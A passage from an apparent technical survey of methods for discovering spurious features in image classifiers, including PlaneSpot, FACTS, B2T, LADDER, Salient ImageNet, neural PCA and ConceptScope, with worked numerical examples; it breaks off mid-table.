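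PlaneSpot, from Plumb and colleagues, uses the classifier's own features again but compresses them much further than Domino does. It takes the images of one class and reduces their penultimate-layer embeddings to two dimensions with scvis, which biologists developed to find cell types in genetic data. Plumb and colleagues chose scvis because both tasks involve finding small groups in high-dimensional space. They rescale the two coordinates to run from 0 to 1 and add a third, the classifier's confidence in the correct class multiplied by a small weight w. They then cluster the images on these three coordinates with a mixture model, choosing the number of clusters by a statistical criterion that penalises extra ones.

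The confidence coordinate serves the same purpose as Domino's labels and predictions. Because all the images belong to the same class, low confidence in that class usually means a mistake. Confidence also separates images that the classifier gets badly wrong from near misses, which a record of right and wrong answers does not. The coordinate needs very little weight. Plumb and colleagues chose w = 0.025, but setting w to zero made PlaneSpot miss many more of the slices they had planted in a tuning experiment.

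The choice between CLIP and the classifier's own features depends on the kind of failure. CLIP separates images by differences that people put into words, while a classifier's penultimate layer separates them by whatever helped it tell the classes apart. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that CLIP embeddings had a much smaller advantage over the classifier's own features when a correlation had caused the slice. They explain that a network that relies on a feature probably represents it. The classifier's own features are therefore a more reasonable choice for finding spurious features than for finding other failures.

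### How the ranking rule changes the answer

PlaneSpot ranks clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors. To see how this differs from Domino's rule, suppose an evaluation set has 200 images of waterbirds and the classifier gets 30 of them wrong. A method finds two suspicious clusters, birds in forests and birds at dusk, and the classifier gets nearly all the other images right.

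| Images | Number | Errors | Error rate | Domino's gap | Error rate × errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds in forests | 40 | 20 | 50% | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Waterbirds at dusk | 10 | 8 | 80% | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| All others | 150 | 2 | 1.3% | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Domino's rule puts the dusk cluster first, and PlaneSpot's rule puts the forest cluster first. When all the images in a cluster have the same label, Domino's gap is twice the error rate, regardless of cluster size. In the forest cluster, the share of "waterbird" falls from 1 among the labels to 0.5 among the predictions, and the share of "landbird" rises from 0 to 0.5, so the gap is 1.0. PlaneSpot's rule also counts how many errors a cluster would explain. Barlow multiplies the error rate by the cluster's share of all errors, which is 20/30 for the forest cluster and 8/30 for the dusk cluster. The results are 0.33 and 0.21, so Barlow also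 puts the forest cluster first.

Domino's order agrees with worst-group accuracy, which also ignores group size. If the two clusters were labelled groups, the worst group would be the birds at dusk, with an accuracy of 20%. But that accuracy is estimated from only ten images and has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. A developer who can investigate only one cluster would probably do better to start with the forests, which account for two-thirds of the mistakes. Concern about rare but severe failures would be a reason to prefer Domino's order.

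### FACTS: making the minority images fail

All of these methods need the classifier to make mistakes, but large networks can memorise the training images on which a shortcut would fail. *FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) measured this on a version of NICO++ in which about 95% of the images with a given context, such as grass, belong to one class, such as birds. After ordinary training, a network's accuracy was only 0.1 percentage points higher on the training images that followed these correlations than on those that broke them, so a search of its training errors would have found almost nothing.

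FACTS (First Amplify Correlations and Then Slice) therefore deliberately trains a second, worse network, using a strong penalty on large weights. The penalty pushes the network towards a simple rule, which is likely to use a spurious feature if that feature is easier to learn than the class itself. The same kind of penalty gave Sagawa and colleagues a weak baseline on Waterbirds, but it is useful here because it widens the gap in training accuracy, which grew from 0.1 to 23 percentage points on NICO++.

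The strength of the penalty has to be chosen without group labels. Yenamandra and colleagues train one network at each of several strengths and stop each at its highest training accuracy. They keep the network whose predicted probability of the correct label varies most among images of the same class. High variance means the network is confident about some images of the class and badly wrong about others, as would be expected if it were following a shortcut.

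FACTS then looks for slices much as Domino does, with two changes. It fits a separate mixture for each class, with 36 clusters, so that images of different classes cannot end up in the same slice. And instead of the predicted label it uses all the logits of the deliberately weakened network, alongside the CLIP embeddings:

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(hᵢ | Sⱼ)^α.

Here hᵢ is the list of logits for image i, and α plays the same role as γ in Domino. The logits contain more information than the predicted class, since two images with the same predicted class can have very different logits. FACTS lists the clusters with the lowest accuracy first. For NICO++'s bird class, where the usual context was grass, the top two clusters showed birds in water and birds at sunset.

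The network that makes these mistakes is not the one a developer plans to deploy, so a slice from FACTS is evidence only that the dataset contains a correlation that a simple network will rely on. The deployed network may not rely on it, for the reasons given earlier about datasets and networks. FACTS also assumes that each image has at most one spurious feature, and a photograph of a hummingbird with both a feeder and flowers would violate that assumption.

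### From mistakes to words: B2T and LADDER

If a single feature causes most of the mistakes in a class, clustering may be unnecessary, because the misclassified images already have that feature in common. Eyuboglu and colleagues saw this in their own tests. On slices caused by a correlation, a baseline that merely sorted images by label and prediction did better than Domino's mixture model. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, start from exactly such a sorting. Their method, Bias-to-Text (B2T), has three steps:

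1. A captioning model writes a one-sentence description of every misclassified image of a class.
2. A keyword extractor picks out the words and short phrases that stand out in these captions.
3. CLIP checks whether each keyword fits the mistakes better than it fits the images that the classifier got right.

The score of a keyword a in the last step is

s(a) = sim(a, D_wrong) − sim(a, D_correct),

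where sim is the average cosine similarity between the embedding of the keyword and the embeddings of the images. This comparison removes words that describe the whole class. For the waterbirds in Waterbirds, "bamboo" scored 2.85 and "bird" scored −0.09. (The published scores must be rescaled, perhaps by a factor of 100, since two cosines cannot differ by more than 2.) "Bird" is common in the captions of misclassified waterbirds, but it fits the correctly classified ones just as well.

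B2T takes its words from captions, so it needs no prepared list of phrases, but it can only find what the captioning model mentions. Kim and colleagues tried five captioning models. With all five, B2T found "man" for the blond people in CelebA and "forest" for the waterbirds, but only one led to "rainforest". They warn that captions may be uninformative for medical and satellite images, which are rare in the web data used to train most captioning models.

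Some patterns are also hard to express as a keyword. Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024) built a toy dataset in which every image of one class had a yellow box to the left of a red box, while images of the other class had the boxes in random positions. The keywords "yellow", "red" and "box" would fit both classes. Their method, LADDER, gives whole sentences to a large language model, which identified the position of the boxes as the likely shortcut.

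LADDER works on one class at a time. It first learns a mapping π from the classifier's own features φ(x) into CLIP's embedding space. Then it computes the difference between the average correctly classified image and the average misclassified one:

Δ = mean of π(φ(x)) over correct images − mean of π(φ(x)) over misclassified images.

Δ points towards whatever the correctly classified images have and the misclassified ones lack. LADDER compares it with a collection of sentences, such as automatic captions or radiologists' reports, and retrieves the best matches (200 for photographs). A language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, receives these sentences but no images, and proposes attributes that the classifier may depend on. For each one, it writes several test sentences that describe the attribute in different settings.

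LADDER then tests each proposal on the images. It averages the embeddings of the test sentences and collects the images of the class that least resemble this average, which presumably lack the attribute. If the classifier's error rate on these images is at least 10% higher than on the whole class, LADDER counts them as a slice. On chest X-rays, one proposal concerned the tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The classifier recognised about 98% of collapsed lungs when a tube was present and 31% when it was absent. This failure is dangerous because the patients without a tube include those not yet treated.

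B2T and LADDER both detect the classifier's reliance on bamboo as a sign of landbirds, but they report it under different classes. B2T looks for what misclassified images have in common, so "bamboo" appears under waterbirds. LADDER retrieves sentences about bamboo forests under landbirds, because it looks for what the classifier's correct predictions share. A user who confuses the two could wrongly conclude, for instance, that the classifier treats bamboo as a sign of waterbirds.

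### No counterexamples, no mistakes

Every method in this section uses the classifier's errors or low confidence, and a spurious feature causes these mainly in images where it suggests the wrong class. Eyuboglu and colleagues define the slice that a correlation produces as the images in which the class and the feature disagree, such as collapsed lungs without tubes and healthy lungs with them. If the evaluation set contains no such images, the slice is empty, however heavily the classifier relies on the feature.

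Suppose that the photographer in the invented waterbird example had never visited a forest, so the 40 forest images were missing. The same classifier would still rely on water, but it would make 10 errors on 160 images instead of 30 on 200. Both ranking rules would put birds at dusk first, and no cluster would suggest that the background mattered. The classifier would also look better, with an error rate of 6% instead of 15%.

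The bird feeder is a real example. ImageNet's test images rarely show an empty feeder, so a search of the test errors would find few mistakes caused by one.

FACTS can find counterexamples that an ordinary network has memorised, but they must still exist in the training data. The training set of Wu and colleagues' MetaShift shelf test, for example, has none. A network that relied entirely on the furniture and the bikes would make no mistakes on those images, however strong the penalty on its weights.

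Developers can sometimes get counterexamples from another dataset. Kim and colleagues ran an ImageNet classifier on Dollar Street, whose photographs come from homes with very different incomes, and B2T returned "cave" for misclassified wardrobes. Many wardrobes in the poorer homes stood in dark rooms that looked like caves. But someone first had to suspect that household objects look different in poorer homes, so choosing the evaluation images still requires some of the foresight that automatic discovery is meant to replace. Methods that search the data or the network's weights directly can avoid this because they don't rely on misclassified images.

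### Where a classifier fails, and why

Even a genuine slice shows only where the classifier fails, not why. A classifier that fails on birds at dusk, for example, might do so because the birds are hard to see. Eyuboglu and colleagues list three common causes: the images are of a kind that was rare in training, a feature that usually accompanies the class is missing or misleading, or the labels are wrong. Only the second involves a spurious feature, but all three can produce a cluster with a high error rate.

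Mistakes can also share a cause other than a spurious feature. When Kim and colleagues applied B2T to ImageNet, they found the keyword "bee" for images labelled "fly". The images showed bees and were mislabelled. One of d'Eon and colleagues' spotlights on ImageNet contained pictures of green plants, often with an animal hiding among them. The classifier may associate foliage with certain classes, but a well-camouflaged animal is also hard to recognise for a classifier that ignores foliage.

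In Barlow's purse example, the error rate was 11 percentage points higher when the buckle was missing. Singla and colleagues call the buckle an overemphasised feature rather than a spurious one, because it is part of a purse. They found the same increase for the Rhodesian ridgeback, a breed of dog. When the classifier predicted this breed, it was wrong 21% of the time overall and 32% of the time when the image lacked a feature that appeared to represent a dog's collar. Unlike the buckle, a collar is not part of the object being classified. The error rates don't show this difference, so a person who knows about purses and dogs has to identify it.

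Singla and colleagues also stress that these links are correlations. Barlow's features come from a second network, so the inspected classifier may respond to something that tends to appear with buckles or collars, such as a close-up view, without representing the buckles or collars themselves.

LADDER's tests have a similar weakness. On Waterbirds, Ghosh and colleagues report an accuracy of 97.3% for flying waterbirds and 68.6% for the others. But LADDER labels birds as flying by comparing images with sentences that describe flight in various settings. If some of those sentences mention the sea, the comparison may partly sort the birds by background, and the accuracy gap could be partly due to water rather than flight.

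These methods can also exaggerate a problem by the way they select images. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises 90% of zebras photographed with people. A method that favours errors might return only the other 10%, so a user would see a cluster of zebras with people, all misclassified. To find out whether the presence of people affects the classifier, the user would need to measure its accuracy on a new sample of such images, chosen without regard to its answers.

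A method can find the right slice and still leave the cause of the mistakes unclear. On CelebA, B2T returns "man" for the blond people whom the classifier gets wrong, and Kim and colleagues infer that the classifier associates blond hair with women. But the classifier may instead treat "man" as evidence against blond hair, as Păduraru and colleagues' search of another such network suggested. Either mechanism would make a classifier fail on blond men, so we can't tell from those mistakes alone which one is responsible.

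## Searching a network's internal features

A network that uses feeders to recognise hummingbirds must compute something that responds to feeders, even if this never causes a mistake on the test images. Researchers can look for it by splitting a class's score into contributions from internal features and working out what each feature responds to. Most of these searches don't require misclassified images. Interpreting the features is the hard part, because each is only a number, and someone has to find out which part of a photograph makes it large and whether that part belongs to the object being classified.

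### Salient ImageNet: five neurons per class

The simplest internal features are the entries φⱼ(x) of the penultimate layer, which researchers often call neurons. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 of them, so ImageNet's 1,000 classes give about two million pairs of neuron and class. Singla and Feizi keep only the five neurons that contribute most to each class. They take the training images that the network assigns to class k and compute

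importance of neuron j for class k = wₖⱼ × (mean of φⱼ over those images),

which is the neuron's average contribution to the logit of the class. Unlike Barlow's selection rule, this measure can pick up a feature that never causes a mistake.

They search an adversarially robust ResNet-50, the kind of network from which Barlow also takes its features. If one alters an image to raise a neuron of an ordinary network, the result mostly looks like noise. With a robust network, something recognisable appears. For each pair of neuron and class, Singla and Feizi prepare three kinds of picture:

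- the five images of the class that activate the neuron most;
- a heatmap for each image, which marks the region that activates the neuron;
- a "feature attack" for each image, an altered copy that activates the neuron even more and so exaggerates whatever it responds to.

The heatmaps help when the five images have several things in common. In one case, the images shared ground, water and sky, and the heatmaps marked the ground. In another, the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, but the feature attack exaggerated the wires.

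Five crowd workers then looked at each set of pictures, along with a definition of the class and three ordinary photographs of it. They chose whether the neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. If a majority chose a separate object or the background, the neuron counted as spurious for that class. The algorithm only selects the neurons, while people interpret them and judge whether they are spurious.

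Singla and Feizi did this for 232 classes, mostly ones that several networks had classified with especially high or low accuracy. Of the 1,160 class-neuron pairs, 160 were spurious, and these came from 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five neurons were spurious. Spurious features were more common among the neurons ranked fourth and fifth than among the top three, so a search that stops at five probably misses some.

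Five images are a small sample for judging what a neuron responds to, so Singla and Feizi checked the judgements. For each spurious neuron, they took the 65 images of the class (5%) that activated it most. Workers compared the five images with the highest activation in this group to the five with the lowest, and for 152 of the 160 neurons a majority said that the heatmaps highlighted the same thing in both sets. The method still requires a feature to appear in a specific part of the image, and Singla and Feizi warn that it may not work for attributes such as gender or race, which a heatmap cannot isolate.

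### Spuriosity Rankings: from neurons to sorted images

Wang and colleagues extended the survey to all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which gave 5,000 pairs. Workers judged 630 of them (12.6%) spurious, spread over 357 classes. The smaller survey found a similar proportion, 13.8%.

Some of these verdicts depended on a single vote. One neuron for "Alpine ibex", a wild goat, went into the dataset as spurious after three votes for spurious and two for core. Two of the majority wrote that the focus was on the mountain, while one of the minority saw the animal's leg and head.

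The work was also fairly expensive. Wang and colleagues paid ten cents per judgement, or about $8 an hour, which implies 45 seconds each. The 768 new classes required 19,200 judgements, which took roughly 240 hours and cost $1,920.

Once people have marked the spurious neurons, sorting the images is automatic. For a class with m spurious neurons, the spuriosity of an image is

(1/m) Σⱼ (φⱼ(x) − μⱼ) / σⱼ,

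where μⱼ and σⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of neuron j over the class. Dividing by σⱼ stops a neuron with large values from dominating the average. If a class has two spurious neurons, and an image activates them 1.5 and 0.5 standard deviations more than usual, its spuriosity is 1.0. Images with the lowest values tend to lack the spurious features, as with the otters on land. The ranking can therefore find counterexamples even when the classifier gets them right, provided that the dataset contains some.

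Training a robust network from scratch is slow and needs a lot of data. Wang and colleagues show that, for a new dataset, one can instead keep the robust ImageNet network fixed and train only a new last layer, which takes minutes. They tried this on UTKFace, a collection of over 20,000 face photographs, and inspected 15 neurons per class. They found a suit and tie for the class "male", the colour pink for "female", and glasses for "Indian". These findings apply to the substitute classifier, which was right about gender 86.5% of the time and race 66.7% of the time. A network trained on the faces in the usual way might use other features.

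### Neural PCA: directions instead of neurons

A single neuron is not always a good unit of analysis, because several neurons may respond to the same thing and one visual feature may be spread over many neurons. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore look for combinations of neurons using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most.

They begin with the products that add up to the logit. For class k, let ψₖ(x) be the list whose j-th entry is wₖⱼ φⱼ(x), and let ψ̄ₖ be the average of these lists over the training images of the class. The centred features c(x) = ψₖ(x) − ψ̄ₖ describe how an image differs from the average image of its class. Their covariance matrix, up to a constant factor, is

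C = Σ c(x) c(x)ᵀ,

summed over the training images of class k. Its eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … are directions at right angles to one another, each of length 1. The directions with the largest eigenvalues are those along which the images of the class vary most.

Since the eigenvectors form a complete set of axes, one can rebuild the centred features from their projections:

c(x) = Σₗ ⟨c(x), vₗ⟩ vₗ.

The angle brackets mean a dot product. The logit is the sum of the entries of ψₖ(x), plus bₖ. Adding up the entries of a list is the same as taking its dot product with **1**, a list of ones. Doing this to both sides gives each component a contribution of

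αₗ(x) = ⟨**1**, vₗ⟩ ⟨c(x), vₗ⟩,

and the logit becomes

fₖ(x) = Σₗ αₗ(x) + ⟨**1**, ψ̄ₖ⟩ + bₖ.

The last two terms are the same for every image, so the values αₗ(x) account for all the differences in the logit between images.

Suppose a network has only two neurons, and an image with centred features (2, 1) scores 3 more than the average image of the class. Let the eigenvectors be (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6).

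| | v₁ = (0.6, 0.8) | v₂ = (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Projection of (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 | 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0 |
| Sum of the eigenvector's entries | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Contribution to the logit | 2.8 | 0.2 |

The contributions again add up to 3. Moving along v₁ raises both entries, so their effects on the logit reinforce each other. Moving along v₂ raises one entry and lowers the other, so the effects nearly cancel. A component can therefore vary a lot between images and still hardly affect the score. The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, but reversing it changes the sign of both factors, so their product stays the same.

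Ranking features by variance can give a different order from ranking them by average contribution, as Singla and Feizi do. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to the "hummingbird" logit in every image of the class, while another adds 4 in the 15% of images with a feeder and nothing in the rest. The average contributions are 1 and 0.6, so the feeder neuron ranks lower. But the variances are 0 and 4² × 0.15 × 0.85 ≈ 2.0, so PCA ranks the feeder neuron first. A spurious feature that contributed equally in every image of a class would have no variance, so PCA would leave it in the constant term, but a search by average contribution could still find it.

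### Choosing ten components and checking them

To see what a component represents, Neuhaus and colleagues generate an image that activates it. They start from a plain grey image g and look for the small change δ that raises αₗ most:

z = g + argmax αₗ(g + δ), subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ 30.

The search starts from a grey image, takes 200 steps and, like the feature attack, needs a robust network. Singla and Feizi start instead from a photograph that already activates the neuron, so their result may only enhance what is there. A grey image contains neither a bird nor a feeder, so whatever appears must come from the network. For one hummingbird component, this search produces an image of a feeder with no bird.

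This image also helps to identify harmful features. If the generated image shows mainly a feeder and the network confidently classifies it as "hummingbird", the feeder alone is probably enough to trigger the prediction. Neuhaus and colleagues generate an image for each of the 128 components with the most variance, then keep the ten components whose images the network most confidently assigns to the class. High confidence is not guaranteed, because the optimisation raises only αₗ, which is one part of one logit.

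A machine-learning researcher then reviewed the ten components of each class, looking at each component's generated image, the five training images with the highest αₗ, and heatmaps for all six. The component counted as spurious only if the generated image showed mainly something other than the object, the five training images consistently showed the same thing, and the heatmaps lay mostly off the object. The review took about 45 seconds per class, or about 13 hours for all 1,000. A second labeller then removed doubtful cases, leaving 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

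At 45 seconds per class, the researcher averaged 4.5 seconds on each component. That is probably enough to dismiss a component that plainly shows a bird, but subtle cases would be easy to miss. The second labeller reviewed only the components the researcher had marked, so this check could remove false alarms but not recover anything the researcher had overlooked.

### Why the two surveys of ImageNet disagree

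| | Neurons (Wang and colleagues) | Neural PCA (Neuhaus and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Features inspected per class | 5 | 10 |
| Selected by | Average contribution to the logit | Variance, then confidence on the generated image |
| Generated images start from | Training photographs | Plain grey |
| Verdict | Majority of five crowd workers | Agreement of two labellers |
| Judged spurious | 630 in 357 classes | 322 in 233 classes |

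The neuron method found nearly twice as many spurious features while inspecting half as many candidates, but its criterion is looser. A neuron counts as spurious if most workers think its heatmap lies off the object, and the feature attack affects the decision only when the heatmap is unclear. The method aims to find any spurious feature, whereas Neuhaus and colleagues look for harmful ones.

The neuron method's list is longer and covers at least 124 classes in which neural PCA found nothing. However, it misses some classes in which neural PCA did find a spurious feature. Neuhaus and colleagues later chose 100 of their neural PCA features, each from a different class, for a test with real photographs. The neuron method had reported no spurious feature in 46 of those classes, including "hummingbird", "koala" and "freight car".

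The two surveys also used different networks, so Neuhaus and colleagues repeated their analysis on the robust network that the neuron method had used. For "hummingbird", the top five neurons all showed similar images and none of them showed the feeder, while the top five PCA components were more varied. For "badger", three of the five neurons had exactly the same five top images. For "groom", four neurons responded to nearly the same pictures, yet the workers had called three of them spurious and one core. PCA gave separate components for the bride, for the ceiling and its lights, and for trees or bushes. PCA components are orthogonal, which makes such duplicates rarer but does not rule them out. In the worst case, "lumbermill", two pairs of components showed largely the same logs and planks.

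Both surveys are limited because they examine networks that few people would deploy. The robust ResNet-50 used by Neuhaus and colleagues classifies 57.4% of ImageNet's test images correctly, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary one in the same evaluation. Wang and colleagues argue that nearly any network will learn the most predictive patterns in a dataset, but acknowledge that their survey would miss a pattern that other networks use and the robust one does not. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore test their candidates on ordinary classifiers with a set of photographs called Spurious ImageNet, and also transfer their repair, SpuFix, to those classifiers.

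### Using the gradient to rank concepts

A method that Vitry and colleagues published in May 2026 avoids this gap by searching the classifier that a developer actually uses. It doesn't need a robust network, but it does need mistakes, so it combines a search of internal features with the kind of error analysis that Domino performs. For each class y, it works as follows:

1. It cuts patches from the images that the classifier assigns to the class, and records the activations a that each patch produces in a late layer of the network. These activations are never negative.
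2. It stacks the activations into a matrix A and approximates A by U Wᵀ, in which every entry of U and W must also be zero or positive. This is non-negative matrix factorisation. The columns of W are the concepts (ten per class for Waterbirds), and U records how much of each concept a patch contains.
3. It takes the class's false negatives (landbirds labelled "waterbird", if the class is "landbird") and false positives (waterbirds labelled "landbird"), and finds out which concepts are active in each image.
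4. It changes the activations of each image in the direction that reduces the loss, and checks which concepts are active afterwards.

The sign restriction in step 2 makes the concepts easier to read. PCA can describe an image as some of one component minus some of another, whereas here an image can only be a sum of concepts, such as some bamboo plus some feathers. Step 4 is a single gradient step,

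a′ = a − d ∇ₐL,

where L is the loss for the correct label and d sets the size of the step. Training would use a gradient to change the network's weights, but this step changes only the activations of one image, so the classifier stays as it was.

Vitry and colleagues expect the step to treat spurious and core concepts differently. A landbird that the classifier missed should still look like a landbird, so what it lacks is probably the usual background, and the step should add it. A waterbird that the classifier labelled "landbird" probably has a land background, and the step should remove it. The bias score of a concept is the average of two rates:

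- the share of false negatives in which the concept is active after the step, minus the share in which it was active before;
- the share of false positives in which it was active before, minus the share in which it is active after.

Suppose a classifier has 20 false negatives and 10 false positives for "landbird".

| Concept | Active in false negatives, before → after | Active in false positives, before → after | Bias score |
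|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboo | 3 → 15 of 20 | 9 → 2 of 10 | (0.60 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.65 |
| Short beak | 16 → 19 of 20 | 2 → 0 of 10 | (0.15 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.175 |

Vitry and colleagues treat a concept as spurious if its score exceeds 0.55, so in this example they would flag the bamboo but not the beak.

With two classes and only a linear layer after the activations, the gradient step adds a positive multiple of w_y − w_other, where w_y is the weight vector of the correct class. This direction is the same for every missed landbird, so the images differ mainly in which concepts were active beforehand. A concept therefore gets a high score if the weights shift the prediction towards "landbird" when it is present, most missed landbirds lack it, and most birds wrongly labelled "landbird" have it.

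A core feature could also meet these conditions. If many landbirds were misclassified because leaves hid their beaks, the step would add the beak concept to those images, and half of the score would be high. The method depends on misclassified images usually containing the core features. This seems reasonable for Waterbirds, where the birds are in plain view, but less so for photographs where objects are often partly hidden.

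Vitry and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.55 using Waterbirds and a set of coloured handwritten digits, where they could compare the scores with a known spurious feature. They also tested for false alarms in networks trained on digits with random colours, which had no colour shortcut to learn. No concept in these networks scored above 0.7, but some scored above 0.55, and the method flagged an average of 1.4 or 2.1 concepts per network, depending on the images used for the audit. In networks that had learned the shortcut, it flagged between 2.7 and 5.7. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more spurious concepts.

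A person still has to interpret the flagged concepts. Vitry and colleagues show the patches that activate each concept most and use an image-labelling program to suggest words for them. For one landbird concept, the program suggested "bamboo", which is easy to recognise as background. For a concept for blond people in CelebA, it suggested "human hair", which sounds like a core feature, but the patches suggested that the concept represented the hair's length and shape more than its colour. Vitry and colleagues treat the words only as a summary. They also note that patches are poorly suited to attributes spread over the whole picture, such as gender, and that a classifier with few errors gives the method little data to use.

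### Concept circuits in vision transformers

In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (September 2026), Chen, Li and Peng claim to discover spurious correlations without human annotation. They study vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process all the patches together through a series of layers. Each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input.

Chen and colleagues train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate part of each layer's computation using a few active units out of 6,144. Because so few are active at once, each unit tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as wheels or a grid. A unit reads from one layer and writes to that layer and later ones. The weight of the link from unit s to a later unit t is

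w(s→t) = ⟨what s writes before t, what t reads⟩.

For example, if s writes (1, 2) and t reads (3, 0.5), the weight is 3 + 1 = 4. The calculation uses only the transcoder's fixed weights, so it needs no images. The resulting map of links is the concept circuit.

However, a large weight can be meaningless. Many units share the same running record, so two of them may overlap by accident but never be active in the same image. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by the share of cases in which both units are active. They tested this on 50 ImageNet classes by replacing the activity of the ten most strongly linked units with its average. For the image half of CLIP, accuracy fell from 60% to 22%. It fell only to 48% when they chose units by the unadjusted weights, and to 50% when they used joint activity alone. The adjusted weights therefore identify units that the network relies on,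 but they don't show which of those units are spurious.

For that, they take a unit that strongly influences the class and compare every earlier unit on two measures:

| Weight to the class's unit | Active together in images of the class | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Often | "Causal" |
| High | Rarely | Spurious |
| Low | Often | Shared by many classes |

The rule is based on the idea that a network should not rely heavily on something that rarely appears with the object. To avoid the bias of a single dataset, Chen and colleagues measure joint activity on images of the class from ImageNet and two other collections. In the two classes they report, the rule identifies graffiti for "freight car" and the feeder for "hummingbird".

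This rule probably would not work as well in general. It relies on spurious features being rare, but many are common. A large share of ImageNet's otter images show rippling water, so the rule might well classify it as causal. It could also classify a core feature as spurious if photographs seldom show it, as with a small bird's feet. Some of the candidates may also result from accidental overlap, which is how Chen and colleagues explain high weights between units that are rarely active together.

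The two reported classes do not test these possibilities, because Neuhaus and colleagues had already found both features. The evidence for an earlier circuit method has the same weakness. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examines the three main circuits for each of seven ImageNet classes, chosen because earlier research had reported a spurious feature in them, and consistently finds that feature. Both results show that circuits can recover a known spurious feature, but it is still unknown how many of the candidates would be correct in a class that nobody had studied.

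The procedure also still requires human work. People labelled the images used to measure the joint activity, and someone has to look at a unit's top images to learn that it represents graffiti. Chen and colleagues list this need for inspection as a limitation. Their rule automates the judgement of each unit, which happens before anyone knows what the unit represents.

### Replacing the human judge

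Wang and colleagues suggest automating the judgment about whether a neuron is spurious more directly, using a segmentation model, which outlines objects in a picture. A program could call a neuron spurious if most of its heatmap fell outside the object's outline. Pennisi and colleagues tried a similar rule, but its results often differed from crowd workers' judgments. Wang and colleagues prefer to keep a person involved, partly so that the person can decide which features the classifier should ignore. They estimate that the work takes 30 to 40 seconds per class with a good interface.

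A language model that accepts images can apply a more detailed definition of "spurious". *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses one to score the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent each embedding with a few active units out of many. The embeddings come from patches of chest X-rays, and the classifier under study is meant to detect a collapsed lung. For each unit, the language model receives a row of X-rays with the patches that activate the unit most highlighted. It returns a short description, a confidence level and a score from 0 (clearly evidence of a collapsed lung) to 10 (clearly spurious).

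The instructions list what to look for, including chest drains, wires, pacemakers, printed text, image borders and the patient's position. They also include a general rule that anything outside the collapsed lung can be spurious, so the model may flag things not on the list. A person has therefore decided in advance what counts as evidence for this diagnosis, and a classifier for another condition would need different instructions.

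## Searching data and weights for named concepts when no mistakes reveal them

A search of a network's internal features usually produces a set of pictures that a person must interpret. Some other methods return words, such as "beach" or "firefighter", and don't need misclassified images either. They are most useful when a dataset has no counterexamples, because a search for mistakes fails there. One approach is to measure which concepts accompany each class in the dataset. Another is to train a simple classifier on the data and inspect its weights.

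### How ConceptScope builds its list of concepts

An audit needs a list of things to count. *ConceptScope*, from October 2025, learns its list from images with a sparse autoencoder. CLIP divides each image into a grid of 16 × 16 patches and represents each patch by an embedding z of 1,024 numbers. The autoencoder converts z into the activity of 32,768 units, f(z), and then tries to rebuild z from them:

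f(z) = max(0, W_enc z), ẑ = W_dec f(z).

Training minimises

‖z − ẑ‖² + λ‖f(z)‖₁.

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt embedding. The second penalises the total activity of the units, so most of them stay at zero for any given patch, and each unit tends to respond to a single recognisable thing. The autoencoder is trained on ImageNet images without their class labels.

The paper discards units that are useless because they never respond strongly or respond to almost everything, which leaves 3,103, about a tenth. GPT-4o then names each remaining unit from the five images that activate it most, at a total cost of about $7. The names are only for human readers, so a bad name could mislead a user but would not change any later calculation.

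A unit's average activity over the patches of an image measures how strongly the concept is present. Its activity in individual patches shows roughly where the concept is.

### Separating core features from context

ConceptScope sorts the concepts of each class into target, context and bias concepts. Target concepts, such as a turtle's shell, are needed to recognise the class and correspond roughly to core features. All others are context concepts. Context concepts that are unusually strong in the class are called bias concepts, and these are candidate spurious features.

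To find the target concepts, the method hides or isolates the patches where a concept is active and checks how well the image still matches the class name. Let P(y | x) be the cosine similarity, in CLIP, between image x and the name of class y. (The paper writes it like a probability, but it isn't one.) For concept c, two scores are averaged over images of the class:

necessity N(c, y) = mean of P(y | x) / P(y | x with c hidden)

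sufficiency S(c, y) = mean of P(y | only c visible) / P(y | x).

Necessity is high if hiding the concept makes the image match the class name less well. Sufficiency is high if the concept alone matches the name about as well as the full image does. The alignment score is the average of necessity and sufficiency. A concept counts as a target if its score is at least the class's mean plus α standard deviations, where α is 0 or 1 in most of the paper's tests.

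In the paper's example, an image from ImageNet's class "freight car" has a similarity of 0.25 to the class name. Hiding the patches that activate the concept "freight train" lowers this to 0.20, and showing only those patches raises it to 0.27. The necessity is 0.25/0.20 = 1.25, the sufficiency is 0.27/0.25 = 1.08, and the alignment score is about 1.17. Graffiti and railway tracks are context concepts, because hiding either one hardly changes the similarity (necessity close to 1) and showing only that one lowers it (sufficiency below 1).

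This test could misjudge a core feature that is small or has a substitute. If a photograph shows both a turtle's head and its shell, hiding the head may barely affect the match, because the shell is enough. The coarse patches also make small parts hard to isolate. A hummingbird's beak, for example, might share a single patch with some of the background.

### The one-standard-deviation rule

A concept's strength in a class is its average activity over all images of the class. ConceptScope calls a context concept a bias concept if its strength is at least one standard deviation above the mean of the class's context concepts. Beaches are the typical context for ImageNet's leatherback sea turtles. About 75% of the photographs were taken there and only about 15% underwater, although the animals spend most of their lives at sea.

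Suppose a class has five context concepts with these invented strengths:

| | Beach | Ocean | Sky | People | Rope | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant context | 0.060 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.040 |
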